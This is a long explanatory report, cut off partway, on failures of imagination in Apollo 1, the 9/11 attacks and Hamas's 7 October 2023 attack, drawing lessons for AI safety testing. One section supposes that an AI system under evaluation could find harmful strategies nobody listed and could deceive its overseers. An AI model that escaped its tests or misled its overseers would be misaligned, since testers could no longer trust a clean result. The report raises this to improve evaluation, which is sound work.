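# Failures of imagination in security and intelligence, and what they predict for AI testing

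## What a failure of imagination is, and why tests depend on threat models

In security and intelligence work, a failure of imagination is a defender's failure to think of an attack route, or to take it seriously enough to analyse and test it. Suppose a locksmith spends a week trying to pick a new lock and fails, and a burglar then comes in through the roof. The locksmith's test was sound, but it covered only picking, and the householder took it as evidence that the house was safe from burglary. Engineers also use the phrase for accidents, where the route is a way for harm to happen and no adversary is looking for it.

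### Threat models and clean results

Every defence or test is based on a threat model, a stated or unstated list of what an adversary wants, can do and can reach. The locksmith's threat model was a person at the front door with a set of picks, and he probably never wrote it down. The roof was an unmodelled route, a way to cause harm that lies outside the threat model in use.

Organisations that worry about such gaps often appoint a red team, people who attack a system or plan as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. This widens the search, but somebody still tells the red team which building to attack, for how long and with which tools, and its members bring their own ideas of what burglars do. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers and governments use it to judge whether the system is safe to train further or release. A clean result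 means that any one of these tests found no problem.

A clean result lowers the probability of a flaw only to the extent that the flaw would have changed the result. Suppose the householder puts the chance of a pickable flaw in the lock at one in five, and the locksmith would find such a flaw nine times out of ten. If the locksmith finds nothing after a week, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4 per cent. Suppose she also puts the chance of a loose skylight at one in five. The locksmith would have reported a clean result whether or not the skylight was loose, so that chance is still one in five.

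A clean result can still be weak, indirect evidence about routes that nobody tested. A tester sometimes notices the skylight on the way to the door, and a builder who fits good locks may well build good roofs too.

The fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 shows how assumptions in a threat model carry over into everything based on it. On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad at Cape Kennedy for a rehearsal, with no fuel aboard. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, a little above normal air pressure, and about 70 pounds of flammable material. The review board, whose findings are reproduced in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), concluded that the most probable cause was an electrical arc near the floor. It also faulted the organisations that ran the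 test for failing to identify the test as hazardous. Frank Borman, an astronaut who sat on the board, told the senators that this failure was the key. Because nobody had classed the test as hazardous, there were no emergency crews present and no written procedures for a cabin fire.

In the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident* hearing, the board's chairman, Floyd Thompson, explained that the criteria for a hazardous test applied to hypergolic fuels, propellants that ignite on contact with each other. This rehearsal involved none, so NASA did not classify it as hazardous. NASA had, however, classified work on the same spacecraft in a vacuum chamber as hazardous because of the vacuum.

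Equipment and training were based on the same list. Another board member told the U.S. Senate hearing that most of the gas masks on the pad were for propellant fumes and only four were for smoke. The crew had practised getting out, but Borman said in the House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight's *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967) that the escape procedures dealt mainly with dangers from the booster rocket and the fuels. A hatch that took about 90 seconds to open seemed good enough for those dangers, and Borman told the senators that the planners had thought it adequate for "every conceivable hazard on the ground". But the hatch opened inward, and an excess pressure of two pounds per square inch inside the cabin held it shut with a force of some 2,400 pounds.

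NASA also had clean results. This spacecraft had spent 62.2 hours filled with pure oxygen without arcs or sparks, but only about six of those hours were at a pressure close to that of the fatal rehearsal. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* hours, its true rate may still be as high as 3/*n* per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. Six hours without a fire therefore could not rule out an average of one fire every two hours. Borman also cited more than 3,000 hours of testing in pure oxygen, but nearly all of that must have been in other craft, with different wiring and contents.

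More hours would have helped engineers estimate how often a fire might start. Before the accident, they had studied the separate question of how a fire would spread through a furnished cabin mostly by burning small samples of material in laboratories. Afterwards they built a full-scale mock-up, arranged the combustible materials as they had been in the spacecraft, and reproduced the fire closely on the second attempt. Thompson admitted that the board would not have asked for such a test before the fire.

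### Three kinds of miss

Misses differ in how far the idea had got before the harm came.

- Nobody on the defending side conceived the route. A museum guards every door and window, and the thief arrives inside a crate labelled as a loan.
- Someone conceived it, and the people in charge judged it unlikely. A bank clerk suggests that robbers could tunnel in from the shop next door, and the manager replies that the rock is too hard.
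- Someone demonstrated or reported it, and the people in charge did nothing. A hotel guest shows the manager that his key card opens the next room, and the manager leaves the locks as they are.

This report calls these routes unconceived, discounted and unheeded, and they need different remedies. More inventive testers may find an unconceived route. With a discounted route, people had already considered the danger but misjudged its likelihood. With an unheeded route, they lacked the will or money to act, which is hardly a failure of imagination. The distinction also affects what a case can prove. An unconceived route is direct evidence for the claim that testers cannot list every danger in advance. An unheeded route is, if anything, evidence against it, since somebody did list the danger.

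Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. After a disaster, someone can nearly always find an earlier memo or novel that describes it, but that is weak evidence that the defenders knew. Officials also have a motive to say that nobody could have thought of it. A fairer criterion is whether someone who could have tested the idea had received it in usable detail.

Apollo 1 is a difficult case under that criterion. Borman told the House subcommittee that, as far as he knew, nobody at NASA, among the contractors or among the astronauts had raised a concern about the conditions of the test. He had missed the danger himself, and most of the board worked for NASA, though he accepted a full share of the blame. But in the same session he said that he and his colleagues knew of earlier fires at Johnsville Naval Air Station and Brooks Air Force Base, and that before his Gemini 7 flight they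 had studied at length how to fight a fire in orbit. A rule already required combustible items to be kept at least twelve inches from any likely source of ignition. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Apollo Fire Tragedy*, NASA had conceded in February that its earlier experience on the ground had left alertness to fire "dulled".

There is also slight evidence of an ignored warning. Thomas Baron, a former quality inspector at the contractor, alleged that he had reported bad workmanship to his supervisors and that they had sometimes done nothing. Thompson granted his account "certain validity" but found it rather vague. The allegations that the board summarised for the U.S. Senate do not include a warning of a cabin fire.

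On this evidence "discounted" seems the best label, because people knew that a cabin full of oxygen could burn but had stopped worrying about it on the ground. If we describe the route more narrowly, as a fire during an unfuelled rehearsal on the pad, it starts to look "unconceived". The label depends partly on how narrowly we describe the route, which is a reason to settle the description first.

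### Where the phrase comes from

Popular accounts trace the phrase "failure of imagination" to Borman's testimony about the fire, where he said something close to it in meaning. On 10 April 1967 he told the House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight that none of the astronauts "gave any serious concern to a fire in a spacecraft". Donald Rumsfeld, then a congressman and later Secretary of Defense on 11 September 2001, asked whether he really meant that, and Borman narrowed the remark to the conditions of this one test. The next day he told senators he believed nobody in the test organisation or the program office had considered the test hazardous, and called this "the unfortunate trap through which we fell". When a senator suggested negligence, he accepted the word but said he would prefer "oversight".

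Others used similar language. In an article in Time's *Space* column, an unnamed NASA engineer called it "our blind spot", and J. Leland Atwood, president of the company that built the spacecraft, said that danger in such a test would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension". However, a committee report that NASA has put online found "no adequate explanation" for the failure to recognise the hazard.

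The famous words do not appear in those answers of Borman's. They probably come from HBO's 1998 drama about the Apollo program, *From the Earth to the Moon*. In a scene quoted on the show's IMDb page, Senator Clinton Anderson asks what caused the fire, and the actor playing Borman replies, "A failure of imagination." The scene fits the general sense of the testimony, but the show is not a transcript. According to The Space Review, Walter Mondale, who had questioned the board as a young senator, resented the show's portrayal of him.

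The 9/11 Commission established the phrase "failure of imagination" in government by applying it to the failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001. Officials still use it. On 31 August 2026 Congress published the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, recalled the phrase and warned that the next strategic attack might involve artificial intelligence, or "capabilities we have not yet fully contemplated".

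By 2018 people were also applying the label to Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that make processors leak secrets through work they have discarded. *Failure of Imagination*, a blog post from that June, doubted that the label fit. The writer had thought of processor caches immediately on hearing about side channels, which are physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal information it was meant to keep secret, but had assumed that the chip companies had dealt with the problem. The same objection can be raised about Apollo. Somebody may well have had the idea, and the people who could have tested it either didn't have it or didn't pursue it.

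### What is different about testing an AI system

People who evaluate an AI system have to decide beforehand which dangers to look for, such as help with building weapons, breaking into computers, and deceiving the people in charge. They write tasks for each danger and decide what score would worry them. But when the system is given a goal, it may find an option that nobody listed.

Unlike a lock, a capable AI system searches among possible actions, and that ability is a large part of what makes it useful. The system being tested can therefore be both the lock and the burglar looking for another way in. This raises the question of how much evaluators can learn from a clean result about strategies they never thought of.

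Tests can still provide some evidence about threats that are not on the list. Evaluators can run the same system thousands of times and read what it did, which no intelligence service can do with a terrorist cell. A system that fails easy tasks on the list is also unlikely to manage a much harder one that is missing from it. That reassurance weakens as systems become more capable and start to pass the listed tasks.

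How much a missed route matters depends on what happens afterward. Most fields cope with unmodelled routes by letting each one happen once. After a burglar comes in through the roof, for example, the householder bars the skylight and adds that route to the threat model. Aircraft makers do this on purpose. George White, NASA's director of reliability and quality for Apollo, told the U.S. Senate hearing that an aircraft program usually sets aside at least one experimental machine, and often three or more, for finding defects. He said Apollo's first manned spacecraft was almost its own experimental model.

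After the fire, NASA adopted a hatch that opens outward in seconds and ran fire tests in full-scale mock-ups. Thompson was fairly sure that it would classify the next such rehearsal as hazardous. These changes came too late for the three men in the cabin, but the program survived to make use of them. If nobody can recover from the first failure, nobody can use its lessons to prevent another. Suppose there are ten unmodelled routes to such a failure, independent of one another, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to it. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, and no earlier disaster will have led anyone to close some of the routes.

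## The September 11 attacks and the Commission's finding

On 11 September 2001 nineteen men from al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist militant group, hijacked four airliners from Boston, Newark and Washington. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Almost 3,000 people died. In November 2002 Congress and President George W. Bush created a commission of five Republicans and five Democrats to investigate. The 9/11 Commission interviewed more than 1,200 people and reviewed over 2.5 million pages of documents.

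The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the eleventh chapter of its report, identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The policy failure was that neither Bill Clinton's administration nor Bush's seriously considered any measure strong enough to deprive al Qaeda of its base in Afghanistan. The capabilities failure was that agencies were still equipped for the Cold War, with air defenders watching for threats from abroad. The management failure was that, on many occasions, the CIA and the FBI each had part of the relevant information but did not combine it.

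The failure of imagination concerned two things, one of which was the size of the danger. Before the attacks, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and senior officials were unsure whether they faced an unusually vicious version of ordinary terrorism or something new. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, sent a protest about delays to Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser. Even he wrote of "hundreds" of Americans killed, rather than thousands, when he asked her to imagine the day after an attack.

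The Commission found that many people had already imagined the method of attack, using a hijacked airliner as a missile.

### Who had thought of it

In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The evidence that they planned to hit the tower is weak. In a note, the 9/11 Commission traced the story to press speculation based on a passenger's account of what the hijackers had discussed.

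Early in 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, who had taken part in a plot in Manila to bomb airliners, told Philippine police that he and the plot's leader, Ramzi Yousef, had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. According to one police document he had a hijacked commercial aircraft in mind, but he described a casual conversation, not a plan. After the 2001 attacks some Philippine officials claimed that he had also named the World Trade Center and mentioned pilots trained in America. The Commission found no evidence from before the attacks that he had. Accounts of what Murad said seem to have become more specific with hindsight.

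In August 1998 American intelligence also heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, thought this improbable because Libya had no aircraft with the range. That was a good reason to doubt the Libyan plot, but it didn't apply to attackers who seized a plane inside the United States. In September an informant described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either report.

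Clarke had worried about aircraft since at least 1996, when he improvised an air defence for the Atlanta Olympics. He told the 9/11 Commission that he owed the idea more to Tom Clancy's novels than to any warning from the intelligence agencies. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia but would need the President to tell them when they could shoot, and no procedure existed for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear answer.

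The FAA's analysts came closest to anticipating the attacks. In August 1999 they summarised the hijacking threat from bin Laden and listed a few main scenarios, including a "suicide hijacking operation". They judged it unlikely, an "option of last resort", because it gave al Qaeda no "opportunity for dialogue" to win the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison.

The FAA's analysts knew what the adversary could do but misjudged his aims. Their assumption had some support, since a December 1998 intelligence briefing for Clinton had described a hijacking plan meant to free prisoners such as Rahman. But a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment for the whole government, had described the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 as wanting to kill many people and having no more traditional political goal. It also listed civil aviation, Wall Street, the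 White House and the Capitol as vulnerable. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who devised the 2001 attacks, later gave interrogators conflicting dates for bin Laden's approval of his plan, late 1998 and early 1999, both before the FAA's analysts called a suicide hijacking a last resort.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, rehearsed for hostile aircraft arriving from overseas. During planning for a 2001 exercise, someone proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from abroad crashed into the Pentagon. The planners dropped it early on, partly because they thought it unrealistic and partly because it would have distracted from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. Even if they had kept it, they would have practised on the assumption that the aircraft would come from overseas and leave them time to identify it and send up interceptors,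 which was not the case on September 11.

In March 2000 a Justice Department lawyer, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the law of shooting down an aircraft used as a weapon. He argued that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy almost any building in the world.

Officials had therefore considered every element of the actual attack, but none of them had considered all of the elements together. Clarke had considered a flight that started inside the country, the FAA a hijacker who intended to die, the lawyer fuel as the explosive, and NORAD's exercise planner an airliner hitting the Pentagon.

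The best evidence on the other side is the Gore Commission, which Clinton set up under Vice President Al Gore in 1996 after TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York. Its members consulted experts inside and outside government, but their report on aviation security concentrated on bombs aboard planes and did not mention suicide hijackings or aircraft as weapons. Murad had already confessed by the time the report came out, yet the commission drew only on the Manila bombing plot that he and Yousef had prepared, and left out the idea the two men had only discussed. People who ask experts for a list of dangers may well get a list of recent attacks. The omission shows that a broad and competent survey can miss a method of attack, but Clarke was worrying about this one in the same year, so it was not beyond anyone's imagination.

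Of the three kinds of miss, the airliner plot best fits "discounted," because people had thought of this method of attack, and the FAA had described it in writing and judged it unlikely. September 11 is therefore poor evidence that defenders cannot think of an attack in advance.

### The four steps and what nobody did

The 9/11 Commission did not stop at showing that officials had had the idea. Since Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence agencies had worked out methods for avoiding another one, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The members interviewed several leading practitioners and reduced the methods to four steps:

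1. Think about how an adversary might launch a surprise attack.
2. For the most dangerous possibilities, identify telltale indicators, things an adversary would have to do beforehand that someone could notice.
3. Where feasible, collect intelligence on those indicators.
4. Adopt defences that would deflect the most dangerous attacks, or at least give earlier warning.

The Commission then compared these steps with the work of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks. The Center's analysts had not studied how an aircraft might be used as a weapon, and had not done a red-team analysis, although suicide attacks were already a main tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists and al Qaeda had used truck bombs and a boat. The Commission believed that a red team planning a suicide attack with an airliner would soon have found that it needed someone who could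 fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorist groups had never had such a person.

That difficulty would have given the defender an indicator. Terrorists who lacked pilots would have to train some, so an analyst could have watched for suspected extremists taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. The Center did not draw up a list of such indicators.

Because there was no list of warning signs, nobody asked collectors to look for them. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported possible terrorist interest in several kinds of aircraft training. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Later that month CIA officials briefed their director, George Tenet, on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the briefing did not change any warnings.

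On the fourth step, neither intelligence analysts nor aviation security experts had examined an aircraft's defences as a whole. The Commission thought that any serious study of suicide hijacking would have suggested stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights, longer no-fly lists, and new training for crews and air traffic controllers. In its 2001 presentation for airlines, the FAA mentioned suicide hijacking but added that "fortunately" it had no indication of any group thinking along those lines. The agency gave airlines 27 special security briefings between May and the attacks, and did not discuss suicide hijacking in any of them.

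The 9/11 Commission's account of the attacks shows how much one unexamined defence mattered. A computerised system for identifying risky passengers selected eight of the nineteen hijackers, and two more were selected by an airline employee who found them suspicious. Selection affected only their checked bags, which staff held until the passengers had boarded. In one case, staff also screened a bag for explosives. Holding the bags was a sensible precaution against a bomber who checked a suitcase and stayed behind, but it did nothing to stop hijackers who planned to board.

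The 9/11 Commission concluded that the methods for detecting surprise attack "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The important exception, it said, was analysts' work on al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Analysts therefore knew how to use the methods, and had used them on the weapons they associated with mass killing. The man who headed analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999 thought alarms about catastrophic terrorism concerned only such weapons, and he doubted even that threat.

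If, as the Commission found, nobody applied the method, the attacks are not evidence that it works or that it fails. The claim that a red team would have found the pilot problem is a judgement made three years later by people who knew the answer. It is plausible, because the need for pilots follows from the plan itself and requires no secret information. But a red team in 1999 would also have written up trucks, boats, crop dusters, poisoned reservoirs and much else. The second step covers only "the most dangerous possibilities", so somebody would have had to rank them, and the analysts who did rank suicide hijacking put it near the bottom. Perhaps a red team that really tried to think like al Qaeda would have dropped the assumption about freeing prisoners. That assumption was the error to correct, and adding another scenario to the list would not have corrected it.

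### Rival explanations

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described the difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, information that points to the coming attack, from noise, the much larger amount that points elsewhere or nowhere. American officials in 1941 had plenty of signals but could not tell them from the noise. On her account, a defender can have all the necessary information and still be surprised. As a caution to itself, the 9/11 Commission began its chapter by quoting her observation that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

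Clarke told the Commission that reports of terrorist threats had numbered in the tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands", over five or six years (CNN, 2004). Even 100,000 reports would come to about 50 a day. He thought analysts could be forgiven for not acting on an old report about aircraft as weapons. His testimony is a strong reason to doubt that a suicide hijacking scenario would have helped if it had simply been added to these reports as one more speculative idea.

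A scenario can also help analysts filter reports. Suppose that one report in 5,000 concerned suspected extremists who were learning to fly. An analyst looking for that indicator could have cut 100,000 reports down to 20, few enough for one person to read in a morning. Nobody had told Clarke about Moussaoui. When a commissioner asked him whether that news would have made a difference, he first said that he didn't know. After the commissioner reminded him that the FAA had warned airlines about hijackings that summer at Clarke's request, he said he would like to think he "could have connected those dots". This is weak evidence because it is a witness's guess about himself, but it fits the Commission's argument.

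In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that the CIA and the FBI failed to prevent the attacks because they had not adapted to terrorism after the Cold War, and that their structures, cultures and career incentives made it hard for them to adapt. On this view, an imaginative official would have achieved little, because neither agency could have used the official's ideas.

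Much of the Commission's evidence supports her. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to his deputies, "We are at war", and asked them to spare no resources. The head of the National Security Agency believed the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials believed it applied to everybody else. The Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, but its new chief did not start work until 10 September. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying threat information on bin Laden "instead of two".

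The handling of two future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, is the clearest example. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Mihdhar had an American visa, but did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. In March it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody acted on it. Their names went onto the watchlist on 24 August 2001. Four days later an FBI analyst asked the New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which set a 30-day deadline that fell more than two weeks after the attacks.

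This required someone to pass on two names, not to imagine an airliner as a missile. The Commission nevertheless doubted that a watchlist alone would have stopped the plot, since neither man was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to get into the country. It also wrote that FBI field offices apparently saw no abnormal terrorist activity in the summer of 2001. In *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a set of annotated extracts from the chapter, a critic objects that the Phoenix and Minneapolis offices did report something abnormal, and that the reports apparently got stuck at the same mid-level office. If that is right, it supports Zegart's argument, because the agents in the field had noticed the indicator without any list and the people above them did nothing with it.

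Erik Dahl, another political scientist and a former naval intelligence officer, argues most directly against the idea that a lack of imagination was the problem. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared attacks that succeeded with plots that the authorities stopped. He found that broad warnings were usually available but rarely enough, and that prevention required precise warning about a particular plot and leaders who were willing to listen.

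In the summer of 2001, the CIA and the White House were convinced that something terrible was coming, but the reports contained little about the time, place, method or target. Officials acted on specific threats, for instance by quickly closing the embassy in Yemen after a threat against it. They had nothing specific at home, and according to the 9/11 Commission the domestic agencies never mobilised. Officials had been much more receptive to warnings in December 1999, when a customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives over the Canadian border for an attack on Los Angeles airport. The Commission found that for a few weeks information flowed freely and Americans from Vermont to southern California were on the lookout.

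Clarke's experience with air defence supports Dahl's view that receptive leaders are needed. After the Olympics, he and the Secret Service wanted a permanent system for Washington, with radar, helicopters, missiles and anti-aircraft guns. He told CNN and the commissioners that the Treasury would not approve it and the budget office would not fund most of it. He said that when you recommend such a thing before an attack, "people tend to think you're nuts". He had imagined the attack and designed a defence, but he could not convince the officials who controlled the money.

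Dahl's account is weaker on where precise warning comes from. The arrest of a man at a Minnesota flight school was very precise information, but it was a warning only to someone who already suspected that terrorists might want to fly airliners. To that extent, imagination has to come first. Agencies can put more effort into finding specific plots, but a former intelligence officer, writing in Responsible Statecraft (2021), argued that the returns diminish very quickly. He recalled that people moved into counterterrorism after the attacks and "began tripping over each other".

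If precise warnings are scarce, the fourth step matters more, because some defences work without any warning. A strong cockpit door stops a hijacker whom no intelligence service has ever heard of. An airline has to take the scenario seriously enough to pay for the door, but it does not have to know who is coming or when. This seems the best case for imagination against Dahl, but it also shows that an idea does little good until someone spends money on it. Clarke accepted that good ideas could arrive too late or in the wrong place. He answered "No" when asked whether the plan he gave Rice in January 2001, which was aimed at al Qaeda abroad, could have prevented the attacks if Bush had adopted it at once.

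### Making imagination routine

The 9/11 Commission wrote that imagination "is not a gift usually associated with bureaucracies", so it wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" it. The Commission added that this takes more than finding an expert who can imagine an aircraft being used as a weapon. The government already had several such experts, but it needed people whose duty was to take such a scenario through all four steps.

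The CIA already had a unit for part of this work when the Commission published its report. Tenet had created the Red Cell almost three years earlier, the day after the attacks, according to Peter Clement's *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* (2021), an article in the CIA's own journal. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* gives the date as 13 September. According to an account on the blog Isegoria, Tenet gave the order on the evening of 12 September and a manager and two senior analysts formed the unit the next morning, which explains the two dates. He told the unit, "Tell me things others don't", and wanted senior officials to feel uncomfortable.

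The Red Cell is small and consists mainly of CIA analysts, with some on loan from other agencies. It began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects. Clement, a former senior manager of CIA analysis, wrote in 2021 that the cell was still challenging assumptions and inventing scenarios outside the usual range.

*Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, another article in a CIA publication, describes an earlier version of the idea. William Colby, then the agency's director, proposed a formal devil's advocate after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had caught American analysts by surprise. The proposal never led to a decision to set one up, but its lessons helped to inspire the Red Cell, which the agency created a day after the attacks of 2001.

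According to a Foreign Policy passage on the blog Red Teams, every American intelligence agency had to have a red team after the attacks, and the military's Central Command got one in April 2006. The CIA's Sherman Kent Center brought analysts together with psychologists and other outsiders to work out how to warn of unusual acts by non-state groups. To address the management problem, the government also opened a centre to merge threat information in May 2003, which became the National Counterterrorism Center in August 2004. Clement recalls that its first director, John Brennan, had to switch between half a dozen computers under his desk, and that getting other agencies to open their databases was even harder.

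It is hard to tell how well the Red Cell works, because if its analysts describe an attack and someone then blocks the route, the attack may never happen and nobody can know whether the prediction was right. Its position within the CIA also limits what it can do. Its analysts can take the first of the four steps and start on the second, but they can't order the FBI to report on flight students or decide what kind of cockpit doors airlines install.

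## The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israel's military intelligence had already employed official dissenters for 27 years when the CIA set up its Red Cell in 2001. Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, still surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Its fighters and their allies crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostage. The 9/11 Commission had recommended making imagination routine, and Israel had tried something close to that, so the attack is some evidence of how well the remedy works.

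### The surprise of 1973 and the official dissenters

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies gather at the front but rated the chance of war as low because of a theory that Israelis later called "the conception". According to the theory, Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the weapons, so analysts took its troop movements for an exercise.

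*The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), by the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, traces the theory to good secret information about what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had said he needed. Sadat dropped that condition in the autumn of 1972, but the analysts kept the theory. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, later acknowledged that he had seen a report warning of war on 6 October itself, according to Ynet's *IDF Military Intelligence*.

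Zeira was speaking to the Agranat Commission, an inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commission recommended dismissing Zeira and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. It also recommended that analysts outside the army assess the danger of war, so that the government would not depend on a single opinion. According to a Hoover Institution paper, every public commission in Israel that has looked at this question has made much the same argument, yet military intelligence has remained dominant.

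Military intelligence also created a unit to argue with its own analysts. The news magazine Al Majalla dates the unit to 1974 and gives its nickname, an Aramaic phrase usually spelled Ipcha Mistabra, which roughly means "the opposite turned out to be true". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of analysis in military intelligence, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's experienced officers criticised the analysts' papers and prepared opposing ones, which went to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

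The analysts whom the unit criticised therefore could not suppress its memos. But the unit had no power to move troops or to make anyone act on the memos they read. By 2023 it was "small and almost powerless", according to The Jerusalem Post.

### What the border defences were for

Israel prepared its Gaza border mainly for tunnels, rockets and small raids. The General Staff saw Gaza's estimated 15,000 rockets as the main threat, and most intelligence resources went to them, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Israel also built an underground barrier to block tunnels, as part of a billion-dollar system of walls and sensors that it completed in 2021. The barrier may have worked well against tunnels, but Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that Hamas's head of operations, Raad Saad, responded to it by planning an invasion above ground.

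The army also reduced its troops on the border because it trusted the barrier, Zitun reported in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, citing the investigations that the army published in February 2025. He added that the air force had no plan for repelling a mass ground assault.

Planners used a reference scenario, an agreed worst case, to decide how many soldiers the border needed. Accounts of that scenario differ. Zitun gives about 70 attackers from two locations, while Ynet's *What we've learned* gives 70 from four to eight. Testimony in Ynet's report on Jericho Wall describes several dozen attackers striking without warning at six to eight points.

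On 7 October, some 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches in the fence, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to army figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Zitun puts the number of attackers at around 5,000. Both figures are more than seventy times what the planners had allowed for. Ynet's *What we've learned* gives 1,175 attackers against 671 available soldiers, presumably counting only the opening assault.

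The army had some experience suggesting that the border was secure. In May 2021 Hamas made smaller attempts to cross it, and The Jerusalem Post reported that troops and sensors stopped them easily. Stopping small raids was weak evidence that the army could stop an attack at dozens of points at once.

### Jericho Wall

Israeli military intelligence had Hamas's plan for the larger attack, so nobody in the army had to imagine it. Israeli officers code-named the plan Jericho Wall. The fullest public description is in a 2023 New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*. Under the plan, which ran to about 40 pages, Hamas would begin with rockets to send soldiers into their bunkers, and use drones to knock out the cameras and automated machine guns along the fence. Gunmen would then cross at 60 points, on foot, on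 motorcycles and by paraglider, and overrun the Gaza Division's headquarters at Re'im.

All of this happened on 7 October. The plan had no date and did not show whether Hamas had decided to carry it out, but it was a much better guide to the size of the attack than the army's own scenario. The number of fighters in the table comes from a 2018 intelligence report on an early version of the plan, described in Newsbeast's *Η ισραηλινή ηγεσία είχε ενημερωθεί για την εισβολή της Χαμάς*, a Greek-language summary of Ynet's reporting.

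| | Army's worst case | Hamas's plan | 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of entry | 2 to 8 | 60 | 114 |
| Attackers | About 70 | About 3,000 in 2018 | 5,000 to 5,500 |

Israel had been collecting information about Hamas's plan for years. According to a chronology from the Israeli broadcaster Kan, reported in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, Israel received information in 2016 and 2017 about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences. In 2018 the army issued instructions to study the threat, but no serious operational work followed. Hamas's plan changed again in 2019, and the version called Jericho Wall reached senior officers in 2022.

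The Jerusalem Post says that intelligence obtained the 2022 version in March, and Ynet says May. The dates may differ partly because the document was obtained before it was circulated, since the Gaza Division's intelligence staff sent out a detailed analysis with maps in May. On either date, Israel had the plan for about a year and a half before the attack.

Senior officers did discuss Jericho Wall. Zitun reports that on 27 July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on it, and that no action followed. In November, a Southern Command document of roughly 60 pages covered a large above-ground attack on a single page and called it a "raid". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023 after holding several of the army's top intelligence and command posts, first heard of Jericho Wall after the war had begun.

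Officers had reasons for setting the plan aside. All armies write plans they never use, and this one looked too ambitious for Hamas. The Gaza Division called it a "compass", meaning that it showed what Hamas wanted to be able to do, not what it could already do. Officials thought that if Hamas invaded, it would send a few dozen men. They also believed that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, did not want a war. He had negotiated permits for Gazans to work in Israel, and Hamas had stayed out of the fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023.

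These reasons were weaker than they looked. Permits and restraint would be expected both from a group that wants peace and from one that wants its enemy to relax, so they were little help in telling the two apart. One analyst was testing the judgement about capability, which was easier to check.

### The warnings of 2023

The analyst, known publicly only as V., was a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. On 6 July 2023 she wrote to colleagues that dozens of Hamas commandos had trained for a day while senior commanders watched. The commandos had practised shooting down aircraft and taking over a kibbutz and a military base. They had used the verse from the Quran that opened the Jericho Wall document. V. concluded that Hamas was building the capacity to carry out the plan.

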